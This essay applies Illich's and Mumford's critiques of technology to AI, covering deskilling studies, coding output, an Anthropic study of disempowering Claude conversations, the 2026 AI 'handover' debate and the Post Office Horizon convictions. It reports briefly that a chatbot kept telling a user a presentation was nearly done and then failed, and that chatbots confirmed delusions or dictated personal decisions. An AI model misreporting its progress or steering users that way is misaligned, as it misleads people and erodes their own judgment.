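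Deskilling in the strict sense means losing an ability, whereas the students and newcomers to Trio failed to gain one. The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations that find at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced software for detecting adenomas at the end of 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The study covered nineteen doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In the three months before the software was introduced, they found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations. In the three months afterwards, they found them in 22.4% of the 648 examinations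 they did without it. This was a fall of 6 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

A Norwegian trial did not find the same thing. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The Norwegian figures in the table count examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so figures can be compared within a row but not between countries.

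| Doctors | Before AI | With AI on | Without AI, after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

In the Polish row, doctors found adenomas less often after the software arrived than before, even when they were using it. But *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes 44 randomised trials in which such software raised detection from 36.7% to 44.7%. If deskilling caused the whole Polish decline, it outweighed the software's help. A change in the patients or in the doctors' workload could more easily explain why detection fell both with and without the software.

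After Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, the centres took in more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully. Zhou points out that the study had no record of how long they spent looking.

Budzyń and colleagues reply that the later patients included more men and more people under sedation, both of which would normally raise detection. Detection was still lower after they adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they call for better-controlled trials. The doctors found large or otherwise worrying adenomas as often as before, so it isn't clear that the lower detection rate put patients in danger.

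The Norwegian result has weaknesses too. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was gone. For the experienced doctors, though, the confidence interval excludes a loss as large as the Polish estimate, but not a smaller one. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect is temporary, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days and the Norwegians had stopped. On this view, the Polish doctors may have kept their skill but looked less hard on days without the software because they were used to its help.

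Two other studies count against a general decline. Pedersen and colleagues cite one by Okumura and colleagues, in which unaided detection did not decline over three years. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report that doctors who had trained with AI later performed better, but the study included only six people. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one.

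### Do the losses exceed the gains?

Suppose the Polish loss is real and permanent. A hospital might still come out ahead, because its doctors find more with the software on. If it uses AI in a share *p* of examinations, the change in its overall detection rate is

*p* × gain with AI − (1 − *p*) × loss without it.

With the trials' gain of 8 points and the Polish loss of 6, the two cancel out when the hospital uses AI in 43% of examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the trials exaggerate the gain, because doctors in the comparison groups may already have got worse from using AI elsewhere. If those doctors had lost the full 6 points, the true gain would be only 2, and the hospital would have to use AI in 75% of examinations to offset the loss. Zhou thinks this is hard to support without knowing which doctors in each trial had used AI. Under either estimate, a hospital would gain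 from using the software all the time but lose from using it occasionally.

A similar calculation doesn't work for homework, because nobody needs the answer to a textbook problem. A student who gets it from a chatbot gains only time. That time may be valuable to a student with a job or a sick parent, but the school assigned the problem so that students would practice.

In commercial programming the product does matter, and releases there have risen far less than coding activity. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, 2026) found in data on more than 100,000 developers that coding activity rose by 180%, the number of projects by 50% and releases by 30%. Tools that complete a line of code raised activity by 40%, agents that work alongside the programmer brought the rise to 140%, and agents that work alone brought it to 180%.

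Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to steps that still depend on people. Suppose writing code is 36% of the work on a release, a figure assumed here to make the numbers fit, and AI makes it 2.8 times as fast while everything else takes as long as before. The release then takes 0.36 ÷ 2.8 + 0.64, or about 77%, of the old time, so a team can finish 30% more releases. Coding activity can therefore grow much more than releases even if AI hasn't damaged anyone's work.

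Releases still rose, so by this measure the tools are not counterproductive in Illich's sense. But people did not spend more time using apps in total, even though there were moderately more new ones. Some of the extra software may have gone unused or only drawn people away from older programs.

Quality could also fall as output rises. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise. This is good evidence against a sharp drop in quality, but a change can be clumsy or hard to maintain without anyone reversing it. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) cites earlier research in which projects that adopted the AI code editor Cursor sped up for a while but built up more technical debt,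 meaning shortcuts that make later work harder.

One person's use of AI may create extra work for others. Scientific American reports that engineers end up helping co-workers with half-finished software written by AI, and that some open-source projects receive more low-quality AI submissions, which take up their main developers' time. A count of the writer's output leaves out this extra work, just as it leaves out the time ten colleagues spend reading the long report.

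A firm's output also shows little about what its staff are learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that records of AI use are far better evidence of how people apply the skills they already have than of whether newcomers acquire any. Controlled experiments can measure learning, but not on the scale at which people now use AI. A firm whose senior programmers learned their trade before 2022 could double its output for years while its junior staff learned very little, and notice only when the senior people left. The paper claims only that the usual data would not show this, not that it is happening.

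### When a lost skill matters

People have always let some skills go. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) give the example of someone who has GPS and can no longer navigate by the stars. They call this deskilling but not disempowerment. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately, judge things by their own values, or act on those values.

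The example is convincing as long as GPS works. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching celestial navigation in the late 1990s and resumed in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. A weekend sailor has less reason to learn it, and even a navy needs only some of its officers to know it. Whether losing a skill matters therefore depends on how likely the tool is to fail, how much harm a failure would do, and whether someone with the skill is close enough to take over.

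People also need some way of noticing that the tool has failed. The crew of the Royal Majesty could have discovered their mistake without navigating by the stars, because the ship carried a second navigation system that worked properly, but they did not compare the two systems carefully enough. Knowing how to navigate by the stars would not have prevented the grounding unless they had also thought to check.

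By this standard, the programmers' result is worrying, because the ability that suffered most was finding faults, which they would need to check an AI's code. Mitchell and colleagues describe how even experienced developers supervising agents assumed that an agent would follow its plan and that code was right if it passed its tests. Someone who doesn't understand a library will find it hard to do much better.

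Word problems are a less obvious case. They require a student to turn a situation into an equation and then solve it. A student who forgets how to solve the equation can leave that to a computer, much as a sailor leaves the calculation of a position to GPS. But an adult who can't set up the equation when comparing two loans may ask an AI the wrong question and get a correct answer to it. Of the abilities in these studies, turning a situation into an equation is probably the one that ordinary people most need to keep.

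How quickly people can recover a skill matters too. If the Norwegian doctors lost any skill, they had regained all or nearly all of it by the time the researchers measured it again. A student who never understood algebra has no skill to regain and would have to learn it from the beginning, possibly years later and without a teacher.

### Illich's three harms

Of the three harms that Illich described, damage to people's abilities has the best evidence. That evidence is fairly good for learners who let AI do their practice. It is weak for experts, because there is a serious alternative explanation for the one study that found a loss, and a later trial found no loss. The damage is not inevitable even for learners. Students who used AI with guidance did about as well in the exam as students without AI, and some programmers used an assistant without apparent loss.

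The ordinary chatbot in Bastani and colleagues' experiment also failed at its own task, if that task was to teach mathematics. It did work for a student who only wanted to finish the homework. Neither the colonoscopy trials nor the software release figures show this kind of failure, since detection and releases both rose while people were using AI.

These studies did not find Illich's threshold. To look for it, researchers would have to give similar people different amounts of AI and then test them all without it. The logic-puzzle experiment comes closest, because people used more AI when it cost them less. People who asked for help in that experiment did worse later, but this does not show whether a little help would have benefited them.

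These tests can't show whether alternatives to AI are disappearing, because each test needed an alternative. The students still had supervised exams, and the Polish doctors still had days with the software off. The firm that He and colleagues studied is closer to what Illich feared. Developers there who preferred to write their own code may have kept all their skill, but they could hardly have doubled their output that way. Still, the pressure came from an employer's order, and in a radical monopoly people have to use the tool even though nobody orders them to. Finding out whether AI has reached that point would require studying firms that let staff choose whether to use it, and checking whether those who decline keep their jobs.

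## Do people accept control by machines because it rewards them, as Mumford held?

In *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics*, Lewis Mumford (1964) asked why his age had "surrendered so easily" to a kind of technology that he thought was ending self-government. He argued that people accepted it because it rewarded them well. He was less interested in people who accept technology under threat, as a programmer does when she has to use AI to keep her job.

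### From the pyramids to the computer

Mumford thought two kinds of technology had existed side by side since the late Stone Age. In democratic technics, craftsmen and farmers make things on a small scale and direct the work themselves, even when they use machines. Authoritarian technics serves a large system run from the centre. It is far more powerful but less stable.

In Mumford's account, authoritarian technics began in the fourth millennium BC, when the first kings organised thousands of villagers for work that no village would have attempted. He saw each such organisation as a machine whose parts were labourers, soldiers and clerks, and later called it a megamachine. The pyramids are his standard example of what one could build. Megamachines also produced harvests large enough to feed cities and to free a trained minority for religion, science and war.

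But people were unreliable parts. Villages resisted, and one missing link in the chain of command could stop everything. Mumford thought automation had finally solved this problem by replacing the people who might disobey.

Loeb traces how, according to Mumford, the megamachine returned. The French Revolution gave the nation state the power that kings had held. During the First World War, governments put scientists to work and introduced modest welfare programmes to keep the public content. The atomic bomb followed, and by 1970 Mumford expected a computer to become the ultimate "decision-maker".

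Mumford was less clear about who would be in charge. In the 1964 essay, nobody is in charge, because authority lies in the system itself, which traps even the scientists and managers who run it. In a later letter, however, he feared "those who control the system". This difference matters for his idea that people are bribed into accepting control, since a bribe normally comes from somebody.

Mumford thought the megamachine kept going because people believed that nobody could resist it and that it would benefit them if they didn't try. Someone can hold one of these beliefs without the other. A person who thinks the system is irresistible but harmful gives in reluctantly, while one who thinks it is beneficial takes part gladly.

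### The magnificent bribe

Mumford thought the modern system had gained its hold over people by accepting one principle of democracy, that everyone should have a share of the goods. Older tyrannies had ruled mostly by force. He called this a "magnificent bribe", and later the megatechnic bribe. People may have food, housing, fast transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities that few could once enjoy. In return, they must ask for nothing the system does not provide and take everything it offers, in the amounts that suit it. He wrote that "once one opts for the system no further choice remains."

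Mumford raised the objection himself: "Is this not a fair bargain?" He granted that the benefits were real but wanted people to consider what they gave up for them. He asked whether it was worth giving up a few years at Walden Pond for a lifetime in Walden Two. Henry David Thoreau lived in a cabin at Walden Pond in the 1840s and wrote a book about living simply. Walden Two is a community in a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner, where planners have trained people from childhood to like the life they lead.

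Mumford couldn't accept satisfaction as proof that a bargain was fair, because the residents of Walden Two would tell any interviewer that they were happy. He cared whether people still directed their own lives. He accepted that people give up some autonomy when they are ill, but thought that giving it up "every day on every occasion" would turn life into a chronic illness.

This explains why he wanted people who use computers to keep the right of ultimate decision. His example in 1964 was the astronaut John Glenn, who had to steer his spacecraft by hand after the automatic controls went wrong. He later mentioned the computer trouble during the Apollo 11 moon landing. Neil Armstrong took over the steering to avoid a field of boulders, though he still needed the computer to turn his stick movements into thruster firings. Both astronauts had trained for years to take over and could quickly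 see that they had to. Someone asking a chatbot whether to leave her husband has no such training and can't quickly see when she should overrule its advice.

### Potters, pyramid builders and personal computers

Small-scale work was not always as free as Mumford suggested, and a small workshop can be as harsh as a factory. He wrote that no slave-driver's whip had left its mark on the pottery of fifth-century Athens, but slaves worked in Athenian potteries.

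Mumford's account of Egypt is also out of date. He thought the first megamachines depended on "ruthless physical coercion, forced labor and slavery". Since the late 1980s, archaeologists at Giza have uncovered workers' tombs near the pyramids and a town where the builders lived, with bakeries and the bones of many cattle. Most Egyptologists now think the builders were mainly conscripts serving in turns, together with permanent craftsmen. Conscription is still coercion, but the state seems to have fed its workers well. Rewards may therefore be as old as the megamachine, and the bribe less modern than Mumford believed.

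Reviewers complained more about Mumford's gloom. Loeb reports that one called him a "prophet of doom" who hated almost everything modern. This is unfair to the 1964 essay, in which Mumford says he is warning, not predicting, welcomes the leisure that machines have made possible, and proposes redesigning cities for pedestrians.

A better objection is that computers moved from the institutions that owned them into ordinary people's homes. Loeb answers that Mumford would probably have seen the personal computer as a democratic-looking gadget that bribes people into accepting an authoritarian system. Loeb also treats a choice between competing products as a choice made inside the megamachine. On this reading, a government mainframe and a home laptop both confirm the theory, and it is hard to imagine a computer that wouldn't. Mumford's own definition of democratic technics is more useful because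 it depends on whether the person doing the work directs it, so the same program could be democratic for one user and not for another.

### When it costs more to leave than to join

Loeb thinks Mumford's bribe explains why people take up a technology but not why they keep using it once they dislike it. People may gain little by joining Facebook when everybody is already there, but they would lose a lot by leaving. Loeb calls this megatechnic blackmail. It differs from Illich's radical monopoly in that the old alternative may still exist, though everyone else has stopped using it.

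When everyone uses a product, each person keeps using it as long as quitting while everyone else stayed would leave them worse off. The product is a bribe if people are also better off than they would be if nobody used it. It is blackmail if they would be better off if nobody used it, because they would all prefer that it did not exist, yet each of them has a good reason to keep using it.

In 2023 the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues estimated these differences for American college students. On average, students wanted about $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while their fellow students kept it. But they would have paid about $28 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up. By these figures, a student who quit alone would be $87 worse off than one who quit along with everyone else. This is strong evidence for Loeb's revision in the case of social media, which people use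 largely because others do.

The same result may not hold for AI, because a chatbot is useful even to someone whose friends don't use it. It could still hold where people compete. A job applicant who uses AI to improve her letter may gain an advantage, but it disappears once the other applicants do the same. Anyone who still writes a letter without AI may then look worse than the rest.

### A week of conversations with Claude

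Most people do not think of a chatbot as part of a megamachine, and when they defer to it, it is usually on a personal matter. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom work at Anthropic, looked for such deference in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions go against their values.

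Researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what someone really values, so the study mostly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these outcomes. The study compares this to seeing a doctor, who controls the patient's prescriptions and much of what the patient understands about the illness. That control creates the potential for disempowerment, but a doctor who acts in the patient's interest does no harm. A high rate of potential would therefore not show that Claude had harmed anyone.

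They rated each conversation's potential for each of three kinds of distortion as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic's summary of the study gives these approximate rates.

| What the conversation might distort | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
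| Actions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

Each kind of severe case occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, which counts against any claim that most users let a chatbot run their lives. But rates varied widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, as did about 5% of those about health or about society and culture. In software development, which accounted for roughly 40% of conversations, the figure was below 1%.

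In the severe cases, some people asked Claude what to say at every step of a romance and sent its messages word for word. Others asked it to judge whether a partner was manipulative and accepted its answer.

An AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, did the rating. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings fell within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. A rater who always answered "mild" would pass on every conversation except those the human rated severe. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the study gives a broad picture rather than precise rates.

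They also found that users appeared to have adopted a false belief in 0.048% of conversations and to have acted against their own values in 0.018%, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back and tell it.

The researchers classified more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe disempowerment potential became more common over that period, with a sharp increase around June 2025. This was partly because people discussed more personal topics, but the rate also rose within the riskiest topics. Mumford might say that people were accepting more control because the rewards had improved. But there are more ordinary explanations. Users may have become more willing to reveal that they were struggling,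 or more vulnerable people may have started giving ratings. And as Claude made fewer basic mistakes, complaints about those mistakes may have become rarer, leaving personal conversations as a larger share of the sample.

### Why did users approve?

People gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind. Mumford would have expected this, because he held that people accept control by machines in exchange for rewards they want.

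But users may have rated the conversations highly because Claude helped them. Someone who can't find the words to end an abusive relationship may have good reason to be grateful for a script. The ratings cover whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that encouraged them to use their own judgment.

Approval fell below average when users appeared to have acted, or judged, against their own values. This is weaker evidence than it seems that people reject the bargain once they see what they lose by it. Sharma and colleagues identified many of these cases by the user's expressions of regret, and people who have just said they regret a conversation are unlikely to rate it highly. Users who had adopted false beliefs still approved more than average, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

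Ratings also show only how people felt at the time. The paper cites two randomised trials of longer-term AI use. Neither found a clear lasting benefit to psychological health or well-being, and in one, people readily followed the AI's personal advice. If these results are typical, some of the rewards do not last, though an adviser can be worth having without making people measurably happier.

If chatbots do bribe people, companies might be training them to do it. During training, a separate program called a preference model scores possible answers, and the chatbot learns to give answers that score well. To test whether this could encourage disempowering answers, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts that invited them, generated 32 answers to each, and scored the answers with a standard preference model. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made little difference to how common disempowering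 ones were. The preference model did not consistently score such answers higher, although users appeared to like them, but it did little to discourage them.

Anthropic describes the problem as people "voluntarily ceding" their agency while Claude goes along with it. This description suits Anthropic, which sells Claude, but the transcripts support it, since users mostly asked for the scripts and verdicts. Mumford could also agree with it, because he held that people willingly accept control in return for rewards.

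### People who feel more capable

Transcripts don't show what happens after the user closes the chat window. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, studied 51 daily chatbot users in New York, Berlin and Singapore. Between April and July 2025, participants recorded short videos about their use of AI, and researchers interviewed them for about two hours in their homes and offices, then later spoke to 12 of them again.

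Participants most often said that AI had made them better able to shape their own lives. The father of an autistic boy had learned enough to judge whether the clinicians he consulted knew their subject. A flight attendant had started making music. A business owner said a chatbot had helped her recognise spiritual abuse and escape a religious cult.

The same chatbot had promised Rhonda a presentation for investors, repeatedly told her it was nearly finished, and failed ten hours before the meeting. She wrote the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot. An American medical student laughed off a made-up figure in investment advice, saying, "Trust can't be broken because I never had it in the first place." People like these expect errors and think the benefits are worth them. Their cases add to the experiments with faulty advice by showing that people can rely heavily on AI without thinking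 it reliable.

The participants with the least stable lives tended to use AI for the most sensitive matters and to report the largest gains. One woman, who had lost a parent and grown apart from her friends, called her chatbot her adviser and "big sister". A teacher in Singapore with plenty of friends used his for paperwork and lesson plans. We would expect this pattern if larger rewards make people more willing to give up control. But the woman had fewer people to ask, and her need for help could explain both how much she used AI and how much she valued it.

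In one finding that closely resembles Mumford's description, Beacock and colleagues reported that participants who felt more capable in their own lives rarely felt that they had more influence over the job market, the government or technology itself. An actor in Berlin said of AI's effect on society, "I can't stop it." She benefited from AI without feeling that she had any share in the power. The study doesn't show that AI took that power away, and she may have felt just as helpless about the economy before she had a chatbot.

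Google paid for the study and employs several of the researchers. The researchers recruited only daily users, so they missed people who had tried a chatbot and given it up. They relied on participants' own reports for most of the gains, and they acknowledge that some gains may be illusory or may come with a loss of abilities people will need later.

The two studies may be describing some of the same behaviour. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether her religious group is abusive, and the chatbot says yes and that she should leave. A rater looking for value judgment distortion might well flag the conversation. If she leaves and is glad years later, she will call it the best advice she ever had. The transcript would be identical if the chatbot had misjudged the group and she had lost all her friends by leaving.

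### Telling a bribe from a fair exchange

In a fair exchange, people know roughly what they are giving up. Some of the daily users did, including an American who used AI for data analysis. He caught himself about to ask it for a simple sum and told himself, "You're getting dumb." The users who adopted false beliefs hadn't noticed what they were giving up, and neither had the analysts in the farming trial, who didn't realise how far the agent had steered them.

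Under Mumford's bribe, people must also take everything on offer. The teacher in Singapore accepted help with paperwork but refused the companionship, and another participant used AI only to look things up. Their choices count against Mumford's claim that no further choice remains, at least in 2025, when they could still use a chatbot as narrowly as they liked.

It is harder to judge what people would lose if they stopped using AI. A woman in Singapore credited the emails she wrote with AI for her higher pay and the respect of her male colleagues. If those colleagues all began to write with AI, she might gain nothing more from it but still fall behind if she stopped. A lawyer in Berlin worried instead that people would think her lazy for using AI at all. Where that attitude prevails, people are penalized for using AI rather than for stopping, so the blackmail Loeb described has not begun.

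An experiment could test whether people still want the exchange once they have tried the alternative. In 2018 Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to leave Facebook for four weeks. Those who left became slightly happier on average, and afterwards used Facebook less than those who had stayed. Researchers could do the same with chatbots, and also measure how well people managed without them. If people came back as eagerly as before, having found that they had given up nothing they cared about by using chatbots, it would be hard to call the arrangement a bribe. If many stayed away, they had probably been giving up more than they knew. If someone came back because her employer expected it, that would be evidence for Loeb.

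### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued publicly about a version of Mumford's bargain with much larger rewards. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) cited unnamed people familiar with discussions at Anthropic. They said some employees believed that humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems, meaning AI far more capable than people. On this view, once AI can cure diseases or prevent disasters better than anyone, refusing to give it authority becomes irrational or even unethical.

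Rival executives objected, mostly without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." Sam Altman of OpenAI said, "I want people to have the agency over the future."

Mills connected the view to earlier remarks by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In February Amodei said that people would want AI to take over in "life-critical, safety-critical cases". In a 2024 essay he described one possible economy in which AI systems distribute resources according to what they think is worth rewarding in people. But he also said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions.

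Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei wanted AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and said that no gain in efficiency or security could justify giving up self-determination. An Anthropic spokesperson had already told Axios, which published Mills's report, that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by the report.

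Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Amodei called handing government to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which he had mixed views. He also thought companies might need to limit how independently AI builds new AI and slow some uses that threaten jobs.

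Commentators disagree about whether to believe Amodei's denial. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it is reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and other Anthropic leaders' statements. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that Amodei's reply did not address his earlier remarks. His remark about life-critical cases fits the denial if he meant tasks like driving. His remark about distributing resources fits less well, since deciding who gets what is a large part of governing, though he raised the idea only as a possibility.

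Amodei also complained that his rivals repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products" (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*). Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, agreed about the slogans. Amodei had a point, because all these companies sell systems that take over more and more work, and Altman had used the same words, "terrible idea", about a gradual handover. OpenAI's leaders did propose limits on AI capability a few days later, but they had not yet given anything up.

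Dean Ball, who works on long-term strategy at OpenAI, thinks the industry quietly expects AI to take over the direction of society. In a lecture reported by The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people share this "silent consensus" because they feel the outcome is inevitable, not because they think it is good. Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) quotes an unnamed employee of a large AI laboratory who says much the same. He told her that rule by a benevolent AI was "not my preferred outcome", but he could see no other option once superintelligence arrived. Ball works for a competitor of Anthropic and Teslo's source is one person, so we can't tell how common the attitude is. According to Mowshowitz, Jan Leike, a safety researcher at Anthropic, rejects Ball's description.

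If Ball is right, these people hold only half of the myth Mumford described. They think the machine is irresistible but do not think it is beneficial. The actor in Berlin felt the same way about AI's effect on society, although she used a chatbot every day. Williams adds that the general public strongly dislikes the idea of a handover. This counts against claim 5, that people consent to losing control in return for rewards. The rewards have persuaded many people to use AI, but those people have not agreed to be governed by it. Those who expect to be governed by it seem resigned to it more than won over by the rewards.

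Much now depends on whether Amodei's distinction between governing and completing a task holds. Mumford made a similar distinction when he accepted that sick people give up some of their autonomy, and he would not have objected to a machine that designs a cancer drug. But suppose a health service lets an AI choose each patient's treatment because it chooses better than the doctors do. Each choice is a task, but together the choices determine how the country spends a large part of its budget and whose illnesses it treats first. Parliament would still have the right to make the final decision, but it would need people who could tell when to use that right.

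## Do institutions trust computers more than the evidence warrants?

A parliament can keep the right to make the final decision and still write laws that make a computer's output very hard to dispute. Claim 6, from Mumford and Postman, is that institutions treat the computer as the final authority. This would be false if officials regularly overturned the computer's output when someone objected, without facing consequences for it.

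An institution can defer to a computer that none of its staff trust. A clerk may suspect that a debt notice is wrong but send it anyway, because the rules treat the computer's figure as proof, because she has forty cases to close that day, or because only a supervisor can change the figure. The person who gets the notice may have nobody to appeal to. Experiments that test whether people follow faulty advice can't detect this kind of deference, because it comes from rules of evidence, burdens of proof, targets and missing routes of appeal rather than from what the clerk believes.

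### The law that presumes computers work

In criminal cases in England and Wales, anyone who wanted to use a computer-produced document to prove a fact once had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault had not affected the document. The UK government's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) reprints this rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984.

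As computer records multiplied, prosecutors found the rule a nuisance. In 1995 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform, proposed dropping it. Computer Weekly reports that the Commission consulted the Post Office, among others. The Post Office brought its own prosecutions, and according to the Law Gazette it complained that cases might fail merely because evidence did not meet "technical requirements". Stephen Mason, who co-edits a legal textbook on electronic evidence, writes that the Crown Prosecution Service also wanted the rule gone. Parliament repealed it in 1999, and since 2000 the courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

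The presumption saves courts from having to prove the obvious, and in principle a defendant can easily rebut it with a little evidence of a fault. The prosecution must then prove beyond reasonable doubt that the computer was reliable. The Law Commission recognised that defendants might know nothing about how the machine worked. It trusted the courts not to convict anyone merely for lacking evidence they could not get, and believed that "such a regime would work fairly".

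Mason cites research by James Christie, who compared the commission's papers with the views of the experts it had relied on. Christie concluded that the commission had misunderstood or misrepresented those experts, because they all wanted courts to focus on whether computer evidence was reliable.

### More than 900 convictions

In 1999 the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system supplied by Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run most of these branches, had to make good any shortfall for which they were responsible. When Horizon showed a shortfall, many paid from their savings, and many ended up in court. *Establishing innocence when computer data indicates guilt* (Elkington, 2024) reports that courts convicted over 900 people of theft and false accounting on the basis of Horizon data between 1999 and 2015. The Post Office itself prosecuted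 most of them.

Defendants had almost no way to rebut the presumption. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, a briefing on the University College London blog Bentham's Gaze, explains that a software bug can look like normal behaviour. Someone who doesn't know what went wrong can't know which records to ask for. Many subpostmasters pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft charge, so no court examined Horizon in their cases. Those who fought took a large financial risk. Lee Castleton represented himself in a civil case over a shortfall of about £26,000. He lost in 2007, had to pay £321,000 of the Post Office's costs, and went bankrupt.

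Eventually 555 claimants sued together. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that errors in Horizon could have caused the apparent shortfalls. The Court of Appeal then began to quash convictions, and in 2024 an Act of Parliament overturned most of the rest at once.

Even if Horizon had been right about nearly every branch, that would not have justified trusting it in these cases. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 10,000 branches, and that 20 subpostmasters steal in a given year and the computer detects them all. Suppose it also shows a false shortfall at 0.5% of the honest branches, or about 50. The computer is right about 99.5% of branches, but only 20 of the 70 people it flags are thieves. An official who knows only the 99.5% figure will think each accused person is almost certainly guilty, when the chance is about 29%. A court needs to know how often the computer is wrong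 *among the cases that end in an accusation*, but the presumption meant that the Post Office did not have to find out.

### Would the old rule have helped?

Elkington doubts that section 69 would have saved the subpostmasters, because the courts had already weakened it. In *R v Shephard*, the House of Lords let a store detective who was not a computer expert vouch for a computerised till. In a later case about a breath-testing machine with an inaccurate clock, the Lords held that section 69 required the prosecution to show only that the computer worked properly, not that its statements were likely to be true.

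The history of Capture, an earlier Post Office accounting program, supports Elkington. Some branches used it in the 1990s, and it too seems to have produced false shortfalls. The first Capture case to reach the Court of Appeal concerns a conviction from 1998, when section 69 still applied.

Elkington argues that the real failure was in disclosure, the prosecution's duty to hand over material that might help the defence. The UK Ministry of Justice takes a similar view in *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, which calls the presumption flawed but blames the convictions on "deliberate failures to properly interrogate and disclose evidence". It adds that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court. Elkington would keep the presumption, make it a crime to withhold evidence gathered for a prosecution, and have judges caution juries about digital evidence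 much as they already do about eyewitnesses.

Bentham's Gaze instead proposes a two-stage procedure. If someone has reasonable grounds to dispute computer evidence that matters to the case, the party relying on it would have to search for the system's list of known bugs, audits and change records. If these were missing or revealed problems, a closer examination would follow. A determined liar could still hand over a doctored list. But the Post Office, which gained from saying nothing about bugs under the presumption, would have faced more scrutiny for its silence under this procedure. The proposal would therefore have made a difference even if Elkington is right that the old rule would not have.

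### Did the Post Office believe Horizon?

Some investigators probably believed the figures, at least in the early years, but senior people had less excuse later. In July 2013 a barrister, Simon Clarke, advised the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer whose evidence had supported its prosecutions had failed to disclose bugs he knew about. The Post Office stopped using him as a witness, but most of the people already convicted did not learn of the advice until after the 2019 judgment.

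The Post Office seems to have been protecting its money and reputation more than trusting a computer. In *Computer says guilty*, a lawyer's account of the presumption, David Allen Green (2023) argues that the law's harshness makes the individual decision-makers more culpable, because they knew or should have known what it would do to defendants. Wiener suspected that people value machines partly as something to blame, but the Post Office blamed its subpostmasters, and to do so it needed everyone to think the machine was right.

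The judges are better evidence for Mumford and Postman, because they had nothing to gain from Horizon. In a February 2026 debate, Lord Beamish, a longtime campaigner for the victims, described a postmistress who defended herself in a case about Capture and told the judge why the computer was wrong. He said the judge dismissed the idea "completely out of hand". Parallel Parliament, a site that republishes debates, includes the speech in *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026).

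### Seven years after the judgment

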